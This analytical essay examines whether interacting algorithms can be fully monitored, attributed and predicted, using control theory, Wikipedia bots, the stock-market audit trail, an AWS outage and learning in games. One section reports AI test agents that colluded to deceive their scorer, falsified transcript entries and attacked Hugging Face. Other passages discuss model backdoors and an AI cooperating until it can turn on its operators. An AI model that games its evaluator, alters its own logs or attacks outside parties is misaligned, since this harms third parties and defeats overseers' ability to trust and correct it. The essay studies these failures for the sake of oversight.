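Results from control theory are more encouraging. Control engineers call a system observable if they can work out its full internal state from a finite record of its outputs and the rules by which it changes. Whether a system is observable can depend more on which quantities are measured than on how many. For example, if an account receives the same unknown payment every day, anyone who sees the balance on two successive days can subtract the first from the second to get the payment. But someone who sees only the payments can never work out the balance, because any opening balance would fit.

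The two booksellers on Amazon formed an observable system in this sense. Anyone who knew bordeebook's pricing rule could have calculated profnath's price from bordeebook's.

Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási extended this idea to large networks in *Observability of Complex Systems* (2013). Their method starts from a diagram of which quantities influence which. Quantities that all influence one another, directly or through a chain, form a group. If a group influences nothing outside itself, at least one of its members needs a sensor, because no trace of the group reaches the rest of the network. The two booksellers' prices form one group, so one sensor is enough. If a third seller adjusts its stock in response to their prices, but neither responds to that stock, their prices can't reveal how much stock it started with. In the biochemical networks the paper examined,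 the sensors chosen this way were sufficient as well as necessary.

The result shows that an observer can know everything about a system without measuring all of it, provided the observer knows the system's rules. Economists who studied German petrol stations had almost every price but still had to guess which stations used software. An AI agent's rules may also change when its developer updates the model.

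Another criticism, made by Aleksandar Haber, Ferenc Molnár and Adilson Motter in *State Observation and Sensor Selection for Nonlinear Networks* (2018), is that a diagram of influences alone can't show whether an observer will be able to estimate the state accurately. Errors are generally larger when observers measure fewer quantities or measure them for a shorter time. Suppose a seller's price moves by a hundredth of a cent for each book in a hidden stockpile. In theory the price reveals the size of the stockpile, but shops round prices to whole cents, so dozens of books can be added or removed without changing the displayed price.

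### Does Ashby's law limit watching or controlling?

W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Roughly, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances, the regulator has 3 responses, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. There will then be at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses. To keep the outcome constant, it would need 12 responses.

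The law concerns control and bears on monitoring only indirectly, because a regulator with 12 responses must be able to tell 12 disturbances apart to choose correctly. It doesn't show that no monitor can cope with a system more varied than itself, although people sometimes read it that way. An observer who only wants to know whether a price has passed $1,000 needs a yes or a no, however many things might have caused the rise. The law's condition also fails for an off switch, which can lead to the same outcome, a halt, after many different disturbances.

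A monitor may also be able to observe actions that it cannot prevent. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), refined Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. For example, a stock exchange can reject an order on its own market but can only observe a price on another exchange.

### Yampolskiy's argument that AI is unmonitorable

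The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2024) argues in *On monitorability of AI* that nobody can monitor advanced AI systems accurately. His definition of monitorability requires people to predict a system's advanced capabilities, and the harm these might do, early enough to intervene beforehand. Someone could log everything a system ever did and still fail to predict these things, so his argument does not directly show that complete observation is impossible.

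Formally, Yampolskiy's task is to predict, for every input, which combination of capabilities the system might display. With 20 candidate capabilities there are over a million combinations, and he treats their number as a sign of how hard the task is. This argument is weak, because 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one combination.

The rest of his case is a long list of reasons rather than a proof. He argues that new abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, that a system might cooperate until it is powerful enough to turn on its operators, that people react too slowly, and that there may one day be trillions of agents. At one point Yampolskiy calls accurate prediction "likely to be impossible", which is weaker than his conclusion. He also states that "by definition" nobody can detect emergent properties in advance, but this doesn't settle which of an AI system's abilities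 are emergent in that sense.

His strongest evidence about the limits of inspection is a result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2022). They showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor in a machine-learning model that lets anyone with the secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. For some kinds of model, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with access to the full code. The result applies to models from untrusted developers and concerns finding a backdoor before anyone uses it. If someone did use it, a log of the model's answers would still contain the wrong ones.

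Yampolskiy considers the objection that seemingly sudden abilities already exist in weaker form in smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made a well-known version of this case in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attributing many apparent jumps to the way researchers score the tests. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80% of the time will solve the whole problem only 11% of the time, but at 95% per step it will solve it 60% of the time. Researchers who score only complete solutions will see a leap even if accuracy on each step has improved steadily. Yampolskiy answers that this doesn't help with abilities that nobody thought to test. He is right, but the number of abilities tested depends partly on how much effort researchers put in.

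He still recommends keeping complete logs of a system's history, continuing to monitor it after release, and having AI systems check one another.

### Does every monitor need another monitor?

A monitor that acts on what it detects changes what other algorithms do, so it is also an interacting algorithm. If it can fail, someone may want a second monitor to check it, then a third to check the second, and so on. Yampolskiy worries that a monitor sophisticated enough to understand advanced AI would itself be hard to understand or control. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) raises "the recursive problem of governing the governor" as an objection to using language models to judge agents' actions.

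A monitor that only keeps records can avoid this problem. Chandy and Lamport designed their markers not to alter the underlying computation. A log also doesn't need a second log to record that someone wrote it, because its entries are evidence of that.

An active monitor becomes part of the algorithmic environment, but whatever checks it can be much simpler. Yampolskiy quotes a proposal by Alexey Turchin for a small, specialised program, perhaps built into separate hardware, that looks for abnormal patterns in a larger AI's data. An engineer can verify a spending limit written in a few lines of code by reading it, so the limit needs no further monitor. Schneider also shows that monitors that can only stop things combine predictably, because two together enforce both rules. Marín and Chaudhary's design uses a similar principle, in which each stage can tighten an earlier decision but never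 relax it. They show that this works for stages that run one after another, but leave stages that run at the same time to later work. They have not yet tested the design's performance in practice.

Schneider's guarantee covers only safety properties. Monitors that together block everything would break no safety rule, but the blocked programs would be useless. Stopping one algorithm can also disturb others. If a monitor halts one seller's pricing software, competitors' software will respond to the frozen price. An active monitor therefore needs to be tested together with the algorithms it may stop, but it doesn't need an endless series of further monitors.

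Monitoring can also change a system's behaviour if the system detects it. Yampolskiy cites Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. Continuous measurement on the road would have prevented this, because the cars would never have been driven unmonitored. But even continuous monitoring would not expose an AI system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, because its record until then would look the same as a harmless system's.

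### Which versions of "never" hold?

These results support some versions of the claim that nobody can see everything and contradict others.

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read separate computers at exactly the same instant | True without a perfect common clock | Synchronised clocks can make the error very small |
| Nobody can assemble a consistent record of one platform | False | The participants are known and cooperate, and the connections are reliable |
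| Nobody can know a quantity without measuring it | False | The rules are known, the sensors are in the right places and the measurements are accurate enough |
| No single record can answer every question about a system | True | Deadlines, repeated runs or access to the program can answer many of the remaining questions |
| A platform's own log can't reveal every outside influence | True | Some influences leave no trace on the platform |
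| Nobody can record every algorithm in use | Unproven | The known obstacles are cost, secrecy and law |

Chiodo and Müller's "never" is closest to the last version, because they are concerned with all interacting algorithms rather than one platform. No theorem here rules out such a record, and platforms can record many outside influences by pooling their logs. But algorithms also affect one another through people. For instance, a shopkeeper might see a competitor's automatic discount and change a setting in her own software. Recording every influence of that kind would require monitoring the shopkeeper as well.

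## Does a complete record make interactions understandable?

A company that logs everything on its own computers still has to make sense of the log. It has to detect harmful events, attribute them to the algorithms responsible and their owners, and explain why those algorithms acted as they did, in enough detail to prevent a repetition. Even with very good records, these steps have taken anywhere from minutes to years.

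### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits the encyclopedia automatically, for example to repair links or remove vandalism. Few places on the internet supervise algorithms as openly as Wikipedia does. A bot normally has its own account, linked to a known owner. On the English edition, a committee called the Bot Approvals Group must approve each bot's task in advance, and bots must describe each edit in a comment. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions, and anyone can read the history of edits.

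In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) searched this history for conflict between bots. They covered 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and identified 1,549 bots. They computed a short code, called a hash, from the full text of every version of an article. Two versions with the same hash almost certainly have the same text, so the later editor must have undone whatever came in between, which Wikipedians call a revert.

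Over the decade, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German one. People on the English edition reverted one another about three times each, but they also edited far less. About 0.2% of the English bots' edits reverted other bots, while 7.9% of people's edits reverted other people.

The pattern of the reverts looked more like fighting. Among pairs of English bots with at least one revert between them, 46% had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs. Some of these exchanges lasted years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots interact as unpredictably and inefficiently as people do. They added that most of the disagreement came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and that it had probably ended in 2013, when Wikipedia began keeping those links in a central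 database, Wikidata.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that most of these bots were in conflict. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots on seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, including 561,936 in articles, then examined individual cases.

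Members of the earlier team had mentioned Xqbot and DarknessBot to journalists as an example of conflict. In one case, Wikipedia's editors kept changing the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In July 2008 one of them replaced the hyphen in "Japan-United States" with a longer dash. In February 2009 another put spaces around the dash, and seven months later a third removed them. The page with the original hyphenated title had to forward readers to the current one. Xqbot updated that page after the February change, and DarknessBot did so after the next change. DarknessBot's edit restored the page's earlier text exactly, so it counted as a revert, although both bots ran the same code and were doing the same job.

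Geiger and Halfaker classified the rest by searching the bots' comments for over 60 patterns and checking random samples by hand. Maintaining forwarding pages and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Their most cautious estimate was that at most 4% were real conflicts, and their best estimate was about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts in sixteen years.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams counted reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues added up each pair of bots' reverts across all the articles where the two had met. Geiger and Halfaker took one article at a time, and found that the reverted bot did not revert back in 93.9% of cases. Suppose two bots maintain forwarding pages for 1,000 articles, and by chance the first reverts the second on 500 of them and the second reverts the first on the other 500. Combining the articles gives 500 reverts in each direction,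 which looks like a balanced fight, even though neither bot ever reverts back on any single article.

Geiger and Halfaker's account is more convincing because they looked at what the bots were doing. But their 0.5% comes from a different set of data, which includes March 2013, when Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. Its owner had approval to remove links that Wikidata had made redundant. Clean-ups like this add many harmless reverts to the total, so real conflicts make up a smaller share of it.

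Their method also depends on comments that the bots' owners wrote in advance, and these can be wrong. In July 2016, a bug caused CyberBot II to delete parts of references it was supposed to repair, while its comments still read "Rescuing 1 sources". AnomieBOT kept restoring the references, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one page. CyberBot II's owner switched it off and fixed the bug after several people complained.

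A slower conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot went unnoticed for over two years, though every edit was public. Mathbot wrote links in a needlessly long form, FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form in its next daily update. This began in April 2010 and ended in October 2012, when Mathbot's owner fixed the problem after someone raised it on a discussion page.

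A revert shows that one text replaced another, but whether it was part of a conflict depends on what the bots' owners wanted and on what had changed in the meantime. Geiger and Halfaker found no general test that separated conflict from routine work using only data about the edits, such as their times and accounts. The interval between edits was a useful clue, because conflicts mostly involved reverts within minutes or days, while the median for all reverts in articles was 62 days. To be confident about a case, they had to read approval requests and discussions, and sometimes ask other Wikipedians.

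### A record of every order on the American stock market

Wikipedia's software produces its log automatically, but American share trading takes place on more than two dozen exchanges, so regulators had to have a common record built. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises these markets, recounts the history in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). For decades, brokers answered regulators' questions about trades on blue paper forms, which were later replaced by an electronic version. Some markets also had their own audit trails, but combining them was slow and often led to errors.

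In May 2010, the month of the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It made the record compulsory in 2012 and approved a plan for it in 2016 from the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. The exchanges and FINRA declared the trail fully implemented in July 2024.

The trail records when a broker receives an order for a share or an option, and each time someone passes the order on, changes it, cancels it or carries it out. Every firm reports the steps it handled with an identification code, and the operator's computers use the codes to join the reports into one history.

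The 2016 plan projected 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the trail received 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated the running cost at $55.8 million a year, but the budget first approved for 2025 was over $248 million. CAT LLC, the company that operates the trail, budgeted $156.4 million in expenses for 2026 (*2026 Financial and Operating Budget*, 2025). At 2024 volumes, that is about one dollar per million events. Brokers' fees are similarly small per unit. FINRA (2026) filed a fee of one dollar per million shares traded for May to December 2026.

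The trail can help regulators reconstruct a crash but not stop one while it is happening, because they do not get the data live. Under the 2016 plan, firms had until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, and regulators were to have corrected and fully linked histories by 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after the trade. The SEC has since loosened these requirements to save money. In September 2025 it allowed the operator to stop making provisional links between records unless a regulator asks for them (Accounting Today, *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*). In March 2026 it relaxed the processing deadlines and allowed the deletion of data older than three years (regalert.today, *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs*, 2026).

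Privacy also limits attribution. The original plan included customers' names, addresses and other personal details, but the SEC gradually dropped these requirements and made the change permanent in January 2026. Each customer now has a code, which lets regulators follow one customer's orders across several brokers, but they must ask a broker to find out who the customer is. The code also doesn't show which program chose the orders.

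The trail is also better at showing what traders did than why they did it. Regulators use it to investigate spoofing, in which a trader places orders they plan to cancel, to mislead others about demand. An older system was no use for this because it recorded only completed trades. The new trail contains every cancellation, but honest traders cancel orders too, so investigators still have to infer intent from a pattern or from other evidence, much as Geiger and Halfaker did with bots.

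The trail's legal position remained uncertain in 2026. The trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group had sued over its funding plan, and a federal appeals court ruled against the plan in July 2025. The court suspended the effect of its ruling so that the SEC could do an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). CAT LLC began 2026 with reserves of $119.1 million and no approved source of income, and its budget showed the money running out by the end of September.

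In February, the SEC declined to immediately stop the operator from spending money collected under the old plan (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*). It approved a revised plan on 16 March (SEC, 2026, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment*), and opponents challenged the new plan in court eight days later. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail at all. The judge paused that case until 15 July.

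In April, the SEC opened a review of the trail's purpose, cost and effect on privacy. It is also considering whether to fund and run the database itself, though no such change is expected before late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*.

### Two copies of one program at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and software over the internet, had an outage in October 2025. AWS owned every program involved, so neither secrecy nor disputes between owners played a part. The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns names into the numerical addresses of computers.

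AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the company kept this directory up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produced plans that specified which computers should handle requests. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently in different locations to put the plans into effect. AWS used three so that the others could carry on if one failed. Late on 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

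1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and it was. It began to update the directory entries one by one but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor picked up one of the newest plans and quickly applied it to every entry.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
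5. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It didn't repeat its check, which was by now out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use. The main entry was left without any addresses.

The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply further plans, so people had to repair it. This kind of fault is called a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which process finishes first. The checks and clean-ups were each sensible precautions. Even complete logs of earlier updates would not have contained this failure if the delays that caused it had never coincided before.

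AWS detected the problem almost immediately because programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB. The failure started at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had traced it to the directory by 12:38 a.m. (12:26 a.m. according to Amazon's statement that day). They restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began.

Further interactions set off by the first failure caused the delay. AWS uses a program to maintain a lease on each physical server, and a server without a valid lease can't accept new work. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually cleared the queue by limiting new requests and restarting some of the machines.

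Another program tested whether the machines that distribute network traffic were working. It began testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, so some working machines failed a test, dropped out of the directory and returned when they passed the next one. This began at 5:30 a.m., and AWS's monitoring detected it at 6:52. Engineers stopped it at 9:36 by switching off the automatic removal of machines.

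AWS had published its full explanation by 24 October, when a public mailing list message quoted by Matthias (2025) mentioned it. Few details are in dispute, although outsiders can't inspect the logs to check them. The explanation doesn't give a reason for the first Enactor's unusual delays. A write-up of a later AWS conference talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, describes a race between three Enactors instead of two. The earlier explanation may have left one out.

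### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. The first message appeared on a shared message board on the evening of 8 July. By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

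These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The first two work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The attack started on 11 July and wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. That was nine days after the attack began and twelve days after the first message.

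OpenAI could have identified the agents sooner because it had transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Hugging Face had a harder task because its staff had to reconstruct about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from the company's own logs, which did not contain the agents' reasoning. Early public accounts described the attack as an attempt to find answers to the test.

Wijk and colleagues used the transcripts and messages to reach a different conclusion. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents then cooperated on ways to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and seems to have been mainly an attempt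 to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected.

The investigators published this explanation on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. They had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. This was too much to read in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of AI model access, which OpenAI provided free.

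Even with this help, the investigators misunderstood parts of the record at first. PHASEONE appeared throughout the messages, and they took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was a name. One agent had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task and set up the board, and a successor with a similar name gave out hundreds of assignments to other agents. They also found that a large share of the agents in two separate groups had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and they don't know why.

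The record was also missing a small fraction of the messages and activity, and some of it was false. The agents looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, some entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsification they found was small in scale, but investigators of future incidents can't assume that an agent won't alter its own log.

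The terms of the investigation also drew criticism. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. One reader, commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as America's transport accident investigators, by law if necessary.

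### Where the time went

| Case | Recording | Detecting | Attributing | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's bots | Immediate | Days to over two years | Immediate, because bots have their own accounts | Years for the reverts as a whole, and researchers disagreed |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Fourteen years from proposal to completion | Depends on regulators' searches | A customer code in the trail, a name on request | Left to investigators |
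| AWS outage | Immediate | Immediate | 50 minutes to trace the fault to the directory | Five days at most to a public account |
| Hugging Face attack | Immediate, with gaps | Five days at most | Nine days | 46 days, with some questions open |

Recording was the slow step only in share trading, where many firms had to agree on a format and on who would pay. On Wikipedia, one of the real conflicts took a long time to detect, and the larger number of reverts took much longer to explain. At AWS, understanding the fault took far less time than repairing the damage.

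AWS and OpenAI each owned the algorithms that caused the harm, yet AWS traced its fault in under an hour and OpenAI took nine days. One likely reason is that the Enactors broke AWS's own service, so its engineers knew at once which company's logs to search. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, whose alarms did not identify the agents' owner. A deployer that investigates only when its own systems break may therefore miss harm that its algorithms do elsewhere. OpenAI could have reduced the delay by having people or programs check the transcripts while the agents were running. No law of logic or physics prevents such checks, though they cost money.

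A better log may not be enough to explain the agents' choices. Some agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. At least one refused, and noted in its reasoning that the activity was malicious. The transcripts contain the reasons each agent gave, but they can't show what would have led the agents that joined to refuse. The most direct way to find out is to run the same models again under altered conditions. METR wants outside experts to be able to do this after the most serious incidents, and to examine the models' training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already recorded 44 cases in which a leading company's agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or reported false results.

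## Can the outcome of an interaction be calculated in advance?

An observer who knew the code and current state of every algorithm in an environment could have calculated the two booksellers' future prices by repeated multiplication. Even with that knowledge, other interactions are harder to predict, for three reasons. No method can answer certain questions about programs in every case. Some systems magnify tiny errors in the starting data until the forecast is worthless. And agents that predict one another may change their behaviour because of the predictions. Mathematicians have proved theorems about each obstacle, but under assumptions that real algorithms don't always meet.

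### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every program and every input.

To see why, suppose somebody had written such a program, called Checker. They could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input. Contrary then runs forever if Checker's answer is "halts", and halts if the answer is "runs forever". If Contrary is given its own code, either answer from Checker will be wrong, so Checker can't exist.

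Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what a program computes, except questions with the same answer for all programs. It covers Chiodo's example of whether code computes n + 1. *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (2020) argues that no learning algorithm can win every winnable game if its opponents have enough information, and derives Turing's theorem from this.

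The outcome of an interaction can be undecidable too, meaning that no method can always predict it correctly. For example, a seller's software might run a calculation, one step a day, and cut its price to zero if the calculation ever finishes, while a competitor's software matches the price. A method that could predict, for every such calculation, whether the market price will reach zero would also solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible.

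However, the theorems concern methods that must work for all programs, with no limit on time or memory. An observer who only needs to know what will happen in the next thousand steps can run a copy for a thousand steps. Limited memory also makes the problem decidable. A program with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n states, so if it receives no outside input and hasn't halted after 2^n steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat forever. With 20 bits, that takes about a million steps. With 300 bits, the number of states exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so waiting for a repetition is impractical.

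The observer also needs the answer before the event. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes predicting a machine as finding its result faster than the machine does. Whether this is possible depends partly on the observer's equipment. Checking whether a text of 1,000 characters reads the same backwards takes on the order of a million steps on a simple machine with one memory tape, but about a thousand on a machine with two. Even without a shortcut, a faster computer can get the answer early by running a copy of a slow system.

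### Can learning algorithms imitate any computer?

The seller's software in that example contained an arbitrary program. Ordinary learning algorithms don't, but *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) showed that one of the simplest can behave as if it contained one.

They studied a matrix game, in which a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of moves. Both players begin with the same mix of moves and adjust it by a rule called the replicator dynamics:

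dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx)

Here xᵢ is the probability of move i, A is the table of payoffs, (Ax)ᵢ is the payoff of move i against the current mix, and xᵀAx is the average payoff. Moves with above-average payoffs become more common. For example, if a player uses two moves with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their current payoffs are 3 and 1, the average payoff is 2.2. The first probability rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the second falls at the same rate.

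Andrade and colleagues started from equations that other mathematicians had found while studying fluids. The equations describe a point moving around a 17-dimensional sphere in a way that imitates a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The team extended the equations to the space around the sphere, shifted them so that every coordinate was positive, and converted them exactly into the replicator dynamics of a larger game. Each program and input then corresponds to a starting mix of moves, and each output to a region of possible mixes. Play enters that region only if the program halts with that output. A general method for predicting whether play will reach a given region would therefore solve the halting problem.

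This result is remarkable for such a simple rule, but the game is very artificial. The proof shows only that about 125 quadrillion moves are enough, though Andrade and colleagues expect that far fewer would be. They also conclude that no general method can determine whether learning will converge to an equilibrium, because convergence is a special case of reaching a region. That conclusion needs a further argument, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be easy. For example, no general method can determine whether a program halts, but an empty program clearly does. They acknowledge that particular games and learning rules may well be decidable.

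The proof also assumes that players adjust continuously, whereas computers work in steps. The step-by-step version, called multiplicative weights, can drift from the continuous path, and the bound on its error grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Andrade and colleagues showed only that, with small enough adjustments, it can imitate programs whose halting is settled within a fixed number of steps. An observer could decide those cases by running the programs. Whether step-by-step learning can imitate every computer still seems to be an open question. The review of earlier work in Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, lists many findings of chaos in such learning but no proof that it can.

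Random disturbances weaken the result further. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas showed in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) that even a little noise can destroy a system's ability to imitate every computer and make its long-run statistics computable. But the noise also makes the system's next few moves harder to predict. Markets and networks are full of small disturbances, so undecidability is probably less of a practical obstacle there than sensitivity to errors.

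### How far ahead can anyone forecast a chaotic system?

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. Suppose an observer's measurement of the starting state is wrong by δ. After time t, the error in the forecast will be roughly δe^(λt), where λ measures how fast nearby paths separate. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the observer can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

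T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Making a measurement a thousand times more accurate reduces δ to δ/1,000. This adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the forecast horizon, regardless of the original accuracy.

For example, suppose λ is 0.25 per round, the observer can tolerate an error of $1, and the starting prices are accurate to one cent. The forecast will last about 18 rounds, or about 46 if the prices are accurate to a thousandth of a cent. The 28 extra rounds amount to four weeks if the algorithms act once a day, but less than three seconds if they act ten times a second.

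Rapid growth alone doesn't make a system chaotic. The two booksellers' prices grew exponentially, and any error in the starting price would have grown at the same rate. A forecast that began 1% too high would still have been 1% too high at the peak.

Computers store their data as exact digits, so an observer who can copy every program and its memory has no starting error, as a weather forecaster would. The observer can run the copies ahead to see what the originals will do. Chaos then limits the forecast only through information that the copies lack, such as a customer's next order or an unexpected delay on the network. For example, copies of the Planner and Enactors made before the AWS outage would not have contained the unusual delays that contributed to it.

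### Chaos among players who learn

To find out how common chaos is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated games between two players with 50 possible moves each. They drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. Each player gives every move a score Q and updates it after each round:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's payoff against the opponent's current mix

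The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the move's score. The parameter α is the rate of memory loss. If α is 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago has about 35% of its original weight. The parameter β, the intensity of choice, determines how strongly the player favours moves with high scores.

Some pairs of players settled on fixed mixes of moves, while others cycled or became chaotic. In the most complex case, a move could be common for a short time and later have a probability as low as 10^−72. Learning was usually stable when the players forgot quickly and one player's gain was the other's loss. It was usually unstable when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated.

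Galla and Farmer also measured the dimension of the chaos, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motion. If there are only a few, an observer can find similar situations in the past and use what followed as a forecast, but if there are many, no realistic amount of data will contain a close enough match. Even then, an observer can predict the type of behaviour from the parameters, for example that two players are likely to become chaotic, without knowing what either will do next.

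Sanders, Galla and Farmer extended the model to more players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016). They calculated that, for p players with unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, learning settles at a single stable point only if α/β is greater than √((p − 1)e), where e is about 2.718.

| Players | α/β must exceed | Largest stable β if α is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
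| 2 | 1.65 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 0.006 |

A hundred players must respond to past payoffs about a tenth as strongly as two players with the same memory, or the stable point disappears. When the players' interests are opposed, the unstable region also grows without limit as players are added. If two players' gains and losses cancel out, any memory loss at all makes their play stable, but with three or more players, play can become chaotic even with some memory loss. When interests are aligned, adding players makes several stable points more likely, in which case the outcome depends on where the players start.

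Simulations give the calculation only limited support, because the payoff tables grow quickly with the number of players and moves. Ten players with ten moves each would need a hundred billion random payoffs. Sanders and colleagues simulated two to five players, and with five they could give each player only four moves. The calculation matched the simulations well for two players and less closely for five. In these games, every player's payoff depends on every other player's move. Most real algorithms interact with only a few others, so counting every algorithm as a player may overstate the risk of chaos.

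Learning is usually much more stable in small games. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) examined games with two players and two moves each. Learning failed to converge only when the best responses formed a cycle, in which each player always had a reason to switch after the other did, and the players reacted quickly. Only two of the 16 ways to rank the payoffs that the players compare produce a cycle, so one game in eight would have a cycle if the payoffs were independent and random.

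The objection that worst cases aren't typical is strong against arguments from undecidability, which requires a special construction, and from chaos in small games. It is weaker for large competitive games, where Sanders and colleagues found that chaos was typical, at least for random payoffs and the family of learning rules they studied.

Economists often try to avoid the problem by forecasting the end point instead of the path. They usually forecast a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. But Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that after seventy years nobody has found a learning rule that always leads to an equilibrium and is easy to compute at each step. They describe two kinds of rule that reach equilibrium in almost all games. The simpler kind moves straight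 towards an equilibrium, but the players must already know where it is, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every such rule has a similar flaw. An observer who calculates an equilibrium therefore can't assume that the algorithms will reach it.

### Can forgetting prevent chaos?

In some cases, the people who design or configure an algorithm can make it more predictable. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, studied a large population of drivers choosing between two roads, where each road becomes slower as more drivers use it. If x is the share of drivers on the first road, the odds x/(1 − x) change each day as follows:

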